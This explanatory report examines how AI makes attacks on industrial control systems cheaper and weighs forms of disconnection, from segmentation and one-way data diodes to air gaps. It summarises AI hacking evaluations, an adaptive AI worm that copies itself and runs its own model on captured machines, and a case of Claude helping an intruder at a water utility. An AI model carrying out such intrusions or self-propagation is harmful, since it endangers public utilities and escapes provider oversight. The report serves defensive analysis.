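# Cheap automated hacking and the disconnection of critical systems

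## The question, and the forms disconnection takes

Electric grids, waterworks, hospitals and banks run on computers. Over about thirty years, their operators have connected many of these computers to office networks and, directly or through those networks, to the internet. The connections save labour and money, but they also give attackers ways in, which AI is making cheaper to find and use. Operators and governments now have to decide whether to remove some of the connections.

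The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *The Galactica option*, put the proposal in its plainest form. In a short blog post of 8 April he asked whether the effort to harden computer systems against AI hackers should include the option to "just disconnect it". (The title alludes to *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which an old warship survives a surprise attack because it has no networked computers.) Sloan doubts that most things ever needed to be online, and he names home refrigerators, electricity substations and his own car. In his view many of them went online simply because they could, during the enthusiasm for "smart" products early in the century. He grants that connectivity has benefits but thinks that exposure to constant attack often outweighs them. He also reckons that an air gap, meaning the absence of any network connection to less trusted networks, makes a system about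 a thousand times more secure. He cites no measurement for that, and it is best read as a guess. He concedes, too, that the method can fail: somebody carried a USB stick into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant and the centrifuges broke. (He places them at Fordo; the sabotage, by the Stuxnet worm, happened at Natanz.)

A refrigerator loses little by going offline. A substation may lose a good deal, depending on which of its connections the owner cuts.

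### The systems at issue

Information technology (IT) handles work such as e-mail, payroll and customer accounts, while operational technology (OT) runs physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. This includes building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks as well as industrial controls. Unlike in IT, safety comes first in OT, and keeping the process running correctly usually matters more than keeping its data secret.

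In a water utility, for example, a sensor measures the level in a reservoir and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches equipment such as pumps on and off. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers readings from all the utility's sites, shows them to an operator and sends the operator's commands back. The National Communications System, a US federal body for emergency communications, explained in an October 2004 bulletin that engineers usually store the pump's instructions in the local controller because the links to remote sites are slow. A site built that way can keep pumping when its link fails, though the operator can no longer monitor it. Other controllers have no stored instructions and wait for commands.

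An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit against operational technology (OT) can cause physical damage. In March 2004, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published a hypothetical example worked out by government and industry researchers. An intruder reaches a power grid's programmable circuit breakers through their modems, lowers the trip setting on some lines from 500 amperes to 200, and raises it on neighbouring lines to 900. Ordinary demand then trips the breakers with the lower setting, which shifts their load onto the neighbouring lines. The breakers on those lines do not trip, and the overload damages transformers that may take a long time to repair.

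Even then, such attacks did not always require great skill. Experts told GAO that someone who knew very little about control systems could break into one with a scanning tool and a factory manual that listed the default password. AI further reduces the skill needed, including for harder targets. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works toward a goal over many steps, running other software and adjusting to the results. In *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) expect such systems to make attacks cheaper, allow more people to carry them out and give defenders less time to respond. They point out that operators of critical infrastructure had long relied on segmented networks and on decisions made at human speed.

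Some of these models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters and anyone can run them on their own machines, even offline. A company that sells online access to a model can refuse an attacker's requests or close their account, but nobody can do either when the attacker runs a copy on their own computer.

### How control systems came to be connected

Utilities began to install SCADA in the 1960s. According to the National Communications System, the first systems ran on a mainframe with an identical one on standby, and had almost no connection to any other computer. Their lines to remote sites carried only traffic to field equipment, often in the manufacturer's own format. Where hourly readings were enough, the central computer could dial a site over an ordinary telephone line. PLCs had even less to do with networks, since factories bought them to replace banks of relays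 and many never needed to communicate with anything outside the plant.

In the next generation of control systems, several minicomputers shared the work over a local network confined to the site. Open standards then changed how these systems were connected. The International Electrotechnical Commission issued the parts of a common protocol for these links between 1990 and 1995. By 2004 manufacturers were selling control systems that ran on ordinary servers, used the Internet Protocol and could spread over several locations, so a utility could lose an entire control centre and keep operating from another.

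Once the control room used the same equipment as the office, connecting the two was easy. The National Communications System judged the main advantage to be that a utility no longer had to pay for a separate network for its operators' terminals. Readings could also go straight into spreadsheets, maps, work schedules and models of the water mains. GAO added that managers gained live data, that engineers could supervise the process from different points on the company's network, and that organisations left modems open for remote diagnosis and maintenance. Central dispatch also depends on such links, because a grid operator needs to know the state of its breakers before switching a section in or out of service. Billing can use the same data, since substations report kilowatt-hours along with voltages. Later, outside suppliers gained standing access to the machines they had sold, and cloud services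 began analysing plant data on rented computers.

Sloan's explanation that things went online because they could fits refrigerators better than substations, since utilities had reasons to connect, many of them to do with cost. His claim that they did not need the internet is stronger, because a substation has to report to its control centre and for decades did so over dedicated lines. Even those lines gave limited protection. GAO noted that leased lines pass through telephone companies' premises, where little protects the data if the utility has not encrypted it.

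In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected a private network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. It disabled a safety monitoring system for nearly five hours. The plant's process computer also failed and was unavailable for about six hours. Slammer reportedly also disrupted at least five other utilities by spreading so fast that it blocked traffic on their control networks. It could not have infected a standalone mainframe of the 1960s, which had no network connection and did not run the software it attacked.

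The equipment made matters worse because its designers had counted on isolation. In *Signals and Symptoms*, Yusof, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built a simulated railway to stage attacks on it, observe that engineers had neglected security in OT because they assumed isolated systems were inherently safe. That assumption no longer holds once OT is linked to IT systems for remote monitoring and access. Control systems typically last about twenty years, so equipment designed for isolation stayed in service long after it was connected. In 2004, GAO found that some devices still used a processor introduced in 1978. Many controllers lacked the computing power for encryption, and operators who installed a security fix without the supplier's approval could lose the supplier's support.

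### Degrees of disconnection

Disconnection can mean anything from changing one modem's settings to cutting a country's links with the rest of the world. The case for one of these measures may be overwhelming while the case for another is weak.

The mildest measure is to remove exposed devices from the internet. Anyone online can reach an exposed device directly, but its operator can put it behind a protected route and still manage it remotely. Many pump controllers are exposed, though it is hard to justify leaving them that way. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, found about 134,000 hosts running exposed industrial control services in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024, with more than 40,000 of them in the United States (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). Geller reported in October that neither the disclosure of new flaws nor hacking campaigns had changed the total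 much (*Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, 2026).

Carelessness only partly explains the exposure. About 70% of the exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, often because a cellular modem is the best or only link to a pump house, a substation or a remote well. The IP address of such a device traces to the telephone company, so a researcher who finds the device may have nobody else to warn. The utility may never hear of the problem, and may not know that a contractor installed the modem. Europe's share of the world's exposed hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32%, and Censys mentions European security rules as a possible factor.

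Segmentation keeps the plant on a network but divides that network into zones and restricts what may pass between them. NIST recommends a buffer zone between the office and plant networks so that no traffic passes directly between them. It also recommends separate accounts on each side, so that an attacker who steals an office password cannot simply reuse it in the control room. Most segmentation is logical, meaning that firewalls and similar controls separate networks that may share equipment. NIST asks operators to consider where they need physical separation instead, in which a vital network shares no switches, servers or other active equipment with any other network.

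A stricter measure is a one-way link using a data diode, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, so a plant can send its readings out while no commands can come back in through the link. Managers still get live data, but a supplier who used to repair the controller remotely has to visit the site. Sites that need two-way traffic can use cross domain solutions, which are controlled gateways that inspect data and transfer it between networks with different levels of trust.

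An operator may also stay connected in normal times and prepare to disconnect in a crisis. The countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which include the United States and Britain, have issued joint guidance on isolating vital OT systems during an attack. Nozomi Networks, a security supplier, named its commentary *CI Fortify* after the guidance. Isolation on demand disrupts normal operations little, but it works only if the plant can run without its network. NIST advises designing systems to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more of the work, and then to fully manual operation.

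Sloan has in mind a permanent air gap. With one, the owner gives up remote maintenance and live data. Some traffic continues, because somebody still has to carry in software updates and new settings. Owners usually adopt an air gap by choice, but a state can require something close to it. Since 2013, South Korea's network separation rule has legally required financial firms to keep their internal networks apart from the internet.

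Finally, in a national cut-off, a government severs or tightly restricts the links between its country's networks and those abroad. If enough governments did this, the global internet would split into national or regional networks with restricted links between them, which is known as internet fragmentation. A national cut-off gives a waterworks only limited protection, because the pumps remain connected to domestic offices, suppliers and households, and so to any attacker who is already inside the country or controls a machine there. An open-weight model downloaded before the cut-off also still works.

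### Three questions that need separate answers

Sloan's post is about what people should do, which does not settle whether operators will disconnect. The rising count of exposed devices is evidence against any general move to disconnect so far. GAO's explanation from 2004 still has some force: owners saw no business case for spending on security because nobody had reported a serious disruption, and the engineers who kept plants running and the staff who protected the networks often did not understand each other's needs. The part about disruption is now out of date. On 30 July 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned of attacks on exposed PLCs that had led to boil-water notices and long spells of manual operation. Incidents like these may change how owners judge the business case.

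AI also pushes operators towards more connection, so a company could well isolate its pumps and add connections to its control room in the same year. Thapa and colleagues find that infrastructure operators are adopting AI tools faster than they are developing ways to check them. They describe a plausible case in which a grid company installs an assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices, each of which becomes another way to influence the company's decisions. They propose what they call bounded deployment, which limits the tool's authority and connections without banning it.

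Whether operators should disconnect depends on the form of disconnection and on the system. Hiding a controller from the public internet may take only a better modem and an afternoon's work. Cutting a substation off from its control centre would end central dispatch, and the utility would have to send people to throw switches. Sloan's thousandfold figure, even if correct, would cover only the security gain and leave out these burdens. It would also have to be estimated for each system, since an air gap adds less protection to a network that is already well segmented.

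The effect of many operators disconnecting is a separate question, because a choice that suits each operator may harm others. In particular, it could make AI harder to oversee. Providers and governments see how people use AI through monitoring, reporting, evaluation and verification systems (together, the AI oversight infrastructure), and much of this infrastructure relies on network connections. A provider receives no data from a model running on an isolated network unless somebody builds a separate channel for it.

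## How AI makes attacks cheaper, and what it has done so far

An attack on a pumping station involves several kinds of work, and AI has lowered the cost of some much more than others. Attackers do part of the work on their own computers, whether or not the station is online. The rest requires a live connection to the station, which the operator can cut.

| Stage of the attack | Does it need a live connection to the target? |
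|---|---|
| Finding targets | Yes, though a scanning company may already have made the connection and recorded the result |
| Finding a flaw | No. The attacker can study a copy of the software or buy the same device |
| Writing the exploit | No, for the same reason |
| Moving through the network | Yes, at least to other machines on the site's own network |
| Understanding the industrial process | Partly. Manuals are often public, but the layout and settings of a particular plant usually have to come from the plant |
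| Causing an effect | Yes, unless somebody carries in a program that acts on its own, as with Stuxnet |

AI's best-measured progress in hacking is in finding flaws and writing exploits. An air gap does not prevent either, but it can make an exploit useless at a particular site because the attacker still has to deliver it there.

### Finding targets

Finding exposed controllers was already cheap before AI because companies such as Censys scan the internet for them. Automated programs also probe any controllers they can reach. Cato Networks, a network security company, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read controllers' memory between September and November 2025, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. Attempts to change what the controllers stored came from a single machine, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

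AI helps more with interpreting the results. A language model can pick out an industrial gateway on a network map and explain why it matters. Claude did this for an intruder at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, who had been looking for data to steal. The attacker still has to decide whether the site is worth attacking. An operator who takes a device off the public internet also removes it from future scans, which protects it from attackers who choose targets by how easy they are to find.

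### Finding flaws and writing exploits

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a summary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance, and combined several flaws into single attacks. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, mainly large technology companies, through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access".

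People in the security field disagreed about how much had changed. Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathered the public evidence and treated the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal based on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum.

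The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

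That advantage helps attackers as well as defenders, because skilled people otherwise spend their time sorting real flaws from imaginary ones. Both still need skilled people, though. Early users reported that they had to direct these models and check their output, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

AI's hacking ability is improving quickly overall. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The figures at the top of the range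 are uncertain because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on them.

Restricting access to one company's model delays attackers only until they can get a comparable model elsewhere. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over who should have Mythos irrelevant. He reads a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that governments can no longer restrict such abilities to friendly actors.

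Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software. An industrial controller, such as a programmable logic controller (PLC), is a harder target because its code is usually secret and an attacker cannot easily watch what happens inside it. The security company Forescout tested how far AI could get in attacking one. Jones (2026) reported the results on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* and noted that water utilities use this kind of PLC.

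Forescout's researchers already had a working exploit for one WAGO controller, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar WAGO controller. They gave Claude analysis tools, the second controller and its internal software. The first AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, crashed the controller but could not take control of it. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw was in the code and helped it interpret other parts of the program. The final stage took eight hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the exploit worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two harmless programs that proved it had control. The researchers then asked for a program that would let them keep issuing commands to the controller, and one of Claude's attempts permanently damaged the device.

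Forescout concedes that the same researcher, working without AI, might have adapted the exploit sooner and more cheaply, without breaking the controller. The test therefore shows no saving on a single device. A saving could come from repeating the work across many related devices at once, if the models come to need less help. They may already need less, since Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and Forescout did not use Mythos Preview. An exploit of this type still works only if the attacker's traffic can reach the controller.

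### Moving through the network

Attackers who get into an office computer usually have to cross several other machines before they reach anything that controls a pump. A conventional worm can do this without supervision, but it carries a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they target stops it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that devises its attacks as it goes. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU).

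The worm examines a machine, guesses its weakness and tries an attack, revising the guess if the attack fails. Once it gains control, it copies itself to that machine and starts again from there. Copies on machines with a suitable processor can run the model, and copies on smaller devices send their queries to those machines. Because the victims' machines do the computing, no AI company can step in, and the attacker pays nothing for each additional infection.

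The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines per run and put working copies of itself on 20.4. Only 44% of its attempts to gain control succeeded, and most of the failures were due to faulty code written by the model. The worm made up for this because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines until one succeeded.

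The conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection. On a real network, many machines have no obvious flaw, and somebody may notice the traffic. The worm also used a shared pool of processors in the main runs. In a separate test, it set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm's low cost also excludes the initial engineering. Guan and colleagues wrote elaborate software to give the model memory, tools and technical guidance, and they have withheld the important parts. A criminal group would have to reproduce that work, but only once.

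The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, and the models did not have to break into the network themselves. Still, at that speed, an operator who planned to disconnect only after an alarm would have had about 16 minutes for the alarm, the decision and the disconnection.

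Both experiments relied on a path between machines. The agents used each response to choose their next step, so cutting the path would have stopped the responses as well as the agents' access.

### Understanding the plant

An attacker who reaches a controller still needs to know how to do serious harm with it. An engineer knows which combination of settings will ruin a machine and which will only set off an alarm, and that knowledge usually takes years to acquire. Help Net Security makes this argument based on the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026.

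In one of these attacks, an intruder at an Israeli food producer altered valves in the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder needed to understand refrigeration but did not need an unusual exploit. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, failed. An error in the code that checked whether it had reached the right target made it delete itself. Its developers had finished the part that spread it by USB stick but had not written the part that would have raised chlorine levels.

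AI can supply some of the knowledge that attackers lack. A specialist quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* worries that anyone determined enough can now feed public drawings and process manuals to a model and learn how a plant's control loops work. This needs no connection to the plant. The manuals don't show how a particular site differs from its drawings, for example because staff replaced a valve or changed an alarm limit. An attacker may find these differences in stolen documents or in live readings from the controllers, and isolation makes both harder to get.

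The company Frenos measured how well models can turn such information into a plan. Of its nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, 2,520 required a model to construct a complete attack on an industrial system from information about the target. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model did better than those three, at 36.2%, while the best American open-weight model reached 5.2%.

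A success rate of 36.2% may understate the danger, since anyone running an open-weight model can try as often as they like. If attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one successful plan about 89% of the time. The attacker would then have to recognise which plan would work, which takes some of the knowledge they wanted from the model. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

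Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Frenos did not name the models. The comparison measured planning, and a plan that looks complete can fail at the first locked account or unfamiliar device. The Booz Allen test is better evidence on execution. So is AISI's simulated industrial attack, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending that network.

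### Causing an effect

Attackers can cause some harm without AI or an exploit. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has connected to exposed controllers using the manufacturers' configuration software, which the devices accepted as legitimate. Help Net Security reports that the group copied project files and falsified the readings on operators' screens. An operator who trusts a false reading may take the wrong action, even if the attacker never sends a command to a pump.

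The damage has been modest so far. Hackers who attacked American water systems in July changed the water pressure in some towns, and the boil-water notices that followed were precautionary. A hack of a British power plant, which *The Telegraph* attributed to Iran-backed hackers, led to a four-day shutdown but did not affect the wider electricity supply. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes both cases.

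### The warning about Siemens controllers

Evidence that attackers were using AI predates Mythos Preview. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted that AI companies had found state-associated groups using their tools in cyber operations. The clearest official account of AI being used against industrial equipment came in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory (AA26-231A) issued by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026.

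The agencies described attackers looking for Siemens S7 controllers in the United States, mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The attackers used commercial scanning services to find devices that were exposed or poorly separated from other networks. They then had AI write scripts, based on public information and freely available software, that could read and change a controller's memory. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers did not need a sophisticated exploit when a controller still had its default password or barely any protection.

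The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, noted that the agencies did not identify the attackers. The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They gave no measurement of the reduction, and Forescout's slow and expensive session suggests that it varies greatly with the task. Writing a script that communicates with a controller through its normal protocol is far easier than taking over the controller's internal software.

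The security company Tenable pointed out that no single patch could end the campaign, because it did not depend on a single flaw. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* recommends taking the controllers off the internet, separating the plant's network from the office network and tightening access. The agencies gave similar advice and also recommended patching the known flaws and, in some places, using one-way gateways for the databases that store plant readings.

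### Why patching falls behind

A patch protects a system only once somebody has installed it. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had been trained. When given the published descriptions of these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders therefore cannot assume that weeks will pass between the announcement of a flaw and its widespread use. Even months were not enough in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused worldwide disruption by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

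Water plants and chemical works run continuously, so their staff may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update the controllers, while offices can install many updates overnight. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation, short testing windows and old equipment among the conditions that much security research overlooks. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and patches appear at random times, patches will be installed an average of six months after release, and missing a shutdown adds another year.

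Testing adds to the delay. The agencies behind the Siemens advisory told operators to test every update away from the live plant and check that it was compatible with their other equipment. A small utility may have no spare controller to test on and no one trained to do the testing. Skipping the test is risky because a faulty update can stop the process it was meant to protect.

Much of the equipment will also stay in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it. Industrial controllers commonly stay in service for 15 to 30 years, and the Siemens models under attack include families that date from the 1990s. Once support ends, the manufacturer normally issues no more fixes, so the owner can only replace the device or keep attackers from reaching it. Replacing it may mean rewriting and retesting the instructions that run the process while the plant is shut down.

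Segmentation or disconnection can protect a controller even when its flaws are unpatched or undiscovered. This protection becomes more useful as AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks. Patching still matters, because an attacker who gets past the barrier can exploit any flaw that remains.

### Old weaknesses and better defences

Many security specialists think the evidence does not yet justify the level of alarm. A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that people in the field were reacting more calmly than governments. Experts told Sabin in August that AI was reducing the time and skill hackers needed to exploit existing weaknesses, but was not fundamentally changing how they break into utilities. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that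 attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could target it.

The Siemens campaign fits this description well, since it relied on known flaws, weak passwords and exposed devices. An operator could stop most of it without an air gap, by closing the public connection and setting a strong password. On this view, AI strengthens the case for the mildest forms of disconnection much more than the case for severe ones.

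Cheaper attacks can change who gets attacked even if the methods stay the same. Guan and colleagues point out that expert attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because tailoring an attack took so much time. A small waterworks with poor security may have been safe mainly because no capable attacker thought it worth a week's work. If the work takes an hour of computing, the waterworks loses that protection, and its weaknesses matter more than they did when it chose not to fix them.

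Defenders can use the same models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said that in under three weeks frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers. Companies like these can fix their own code and send the update to users within days, so finding a flaw before attackers do gives them an advantage.

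A water utility gains less from the same discovery. The manufacturer has to write the fix, and installing it requires a shutdown and a trained engineer. AI may help manufacturers build safer controllers, but those could take decades to replace the ones now running the pumps. Until then, attackers may be able to use a newly published flaw before the utility can fix it, unless the utility has already blocked attackers' route to its controllers.

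## How segmentation, data diodes and air gaps work

A hypothetical water plant illustrates what each form of disconnection does. The plant's programmable logic controller (PLC) starts a pump when a sensor shows that the reservoir has fallen below 2.5 metres. A database called a historian stores the sensor's readings, which an analyst in the utility's office uses to forecast demand. A contractor in another city sometimes changes the level at which the pump starts.

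The reading has to travel out to the analyst, and the contractor's command has to travel in to the PLC. An attacker who wants to empty the reservoir also needs a route in.

| Arrangement | Does the reading reach the analyst? | Does the contractor's command reach the PLC? | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network | Yes, directly | Yes, and so can anyone else's | Nothing |
| Firewalled zones | Yes, through a copy of the historian | Yes, through a supervised gateway | Direct connections between office and plant |
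| Outward data diode | Yes | No | Remote control and remote repair over that link |
| Cross domain solution | Yes, after checks | Only in forms the owner has approved | Remote desktop sessions and anything else not on the approved list |
| Air gap | Only if somebody phones it through or carries it out | No | Live data, remote control and remote repair |

In all five arrangements, the PLC can still start the pump by itself because the sensor, the PLC and the pump stay connected to one another.

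### A flat network

In a flat network, every device can send traffic to every other device. The analyst can take readings directly from the plant. The contractor logs in through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection over the internet, and can then reach every device in the plant, not just the pump's PLC. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies warn about this case in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, since anyone who misuses the contractor's access could compromise several systems.

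*Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2021) explains that most older control systems cannot check who sent a command. It cites experiments in which forged commands tripped a circuit breaker. In a few cases the breaker reported that it had opened, but the control centre did not respond because it had not ordered the change.

### Firewalled zones

With firewalled zones, the plant's historian copies its readings to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the office, and the analyst queries the copy. A gateway in the buffer zone checks the contractor's identity when they log in and relays their session to the PLC. If hackers break into the contractor's company, the utility can close that one route, whereas on a flat network it would have to cut every outside connection.

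Water utilities have particular reason to control remote access. Cybersecurity Dive reports that remote-access software has enabled several Iran-linked campaigns against American water systems. NIST's *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (June 2026) gives example designs for safer remote access at utilities of different sizes.

Firewalls vary in how closely they examine traffic. An access list allows or blocks packets by address, port and protocol, and NCSC considers this the minimum between zones. A stateful firewall also tracks connections, so it can admit replies to requests from inside and block unsolicited packets. Deep packet inspection examines the contents and can distinguish a command that reads the reservoir level from one that changes a setting. The utility could therefore let the office read from every PLC but block all its write commands. If the traffic is encrypted,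 the firewall has to decrypt it first, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read and alter everything that passes through.

A firewall is a computer running software, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software can rewrite the firewall's rules (Story and den Besten, 2026, *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*). NCSC advises operators to open all connections from the plant's side, which removes the inbound ports that attackers look for. But replies still travel inward over those connections, and a reply from a hacked server can carry an attack.

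### The one-way link

An ordinary fibre-optic link carries light in both directions, with a transmitter and a receiver at each end. A data diode has no working transmitter at one end. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten built a diode for about $70 from two media converters, which turn electrical network signals into light, and a fibre splitter. The splitter sent the plant side's light to the receiving converter and looped some of it back to the sending converter, which would not set up a link without an incoming signal. They covered the receiving converter's transmitter with electrical tape.

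At the water plant, the diode points from the historian to the office. The contractor's command would have to cross the fibre as light from the office end, which has no transmitter. A stolen password or an undiscovered flaw does not help an attacker, because software cannot add a transmitter. The diode also blocks commands from the legitimate contractor. If the forecast suggests that the pump should start earlier, the analyst can phone the control room. Chan and Zhou note that all feedback has to pass through people in this way.

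A diode controls only the direction of traffic on the link where it is installed. Malware already inside the plant could use an outward diode to send stolen data to the office, and a forgotten modem on the pump would still let commands in.

The right direction for a diode depends on what the owner wants to protect, which Story and den Besten explain with two formal models of security. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems cannot corrupt a system that receives nothing from them, so a water plant points its diode outward. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a system that sends nothing out cannot leak secrets, even after an attacker has compromised it. An intelligence agency therefore points its diode inward and accepts that malware may come in with the data.

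### Getting data across without replies

Most ordinary network traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which depends on replies. The sender requests a connection, the receiver replies, and the sender confirms. During the transfer, the receiver acknowledges the data, and the sender repeats anything that was not acknowledged. Across a diode, the connection request arrives but the reply cannot return, so the sender eventually stops trying without sending any readings. A computer also normally gets the receiver's hardware address by sending a request and waiting for a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for some programs.

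Suppliers solve this with a proxy, a program that stands in for the missing partner, on each side of the fibre. Chan and Zhou describe the sequence, which at the water plant would run as follows:

1. The historian opens a TCP connection to the proxy on the plant side. The proxy completes the handshake and acknowledges the reading, as the office database would.
2. The proxy repackages the reading and sends it across the fibre by a method that needs no reply, such as the User Datagram Protocol (UDP).
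3. The proxy on the office side unpacks the reading, opens its own TCP connection to the office database and delivers it.
4. The database acknowledges the reading to the office-side proxy, and the acknowledgement goes no further.

The acknowledgement that the historian receives therefore shows only that the first proxy received the reading. If the reading is lost after that, the historian receives no indication. Some traffic relies less on the proxies because it doesn't depend on replies. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives system log messages as an example.

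The receiver cannot signal that data is missing, so engineers have to prevent losses or send enough extra data to repair them. Story and den Besten repeatedly sent one gigabit through their diode with different settings. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre but were lost in the receiving computer, because its program read them too slowly and the buffer overflowed. About one packet in 50 million was lost for other reasons. Sending more slowly usually helped, but with some settings it made failures more common.

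Lost packets tended to come in clusters, so a spare copy sent immediately after the original could be lost too. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so it can recover from a gap of up to 100 packets. With this repetition, all 10,000 transfers succeeded at every speed they tested. Other programs use forward error correction, in which the sender adds repair data that lets the receiver reconstruct missing packets. One of them, lidi, from the French cybersecurity agency, failed in 0.7% of transfers when the repair data equalled 2% of the original data and in none when it equalled 50%. Netcat, a basic tool with no protection against loss, failed in about 6%.

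When repair fails, the receiving side can detect the problem using a checksum, but somebody has to restart the transfer from the sending side. In Cogent DataHub, a commercial product, the user sets the sending buffer back to a time before the gap, so some data arrives twice. A lost alarm might matter, though a lost reservoir reading hardly does if another follows a few seconds later.

Story and den Besten tested only two models of small computer, and one of them, the Mac mini, crashed after 35 to 71 hours in three long runs. They expect such crashes would be an obstacle in industrial use. Their diode cost only $70, but a plant also needs reliable computers at both ends. Commercial suppliers publish no reliability figures for comparison.

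### How a diode can harm a plant

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Advice for isolating vital systems* with its Five Eyes partners. The agencies warn that a badly deployed diode can harm operations, for example by dropping handshakes, and tell operators to consult specialists before using one.

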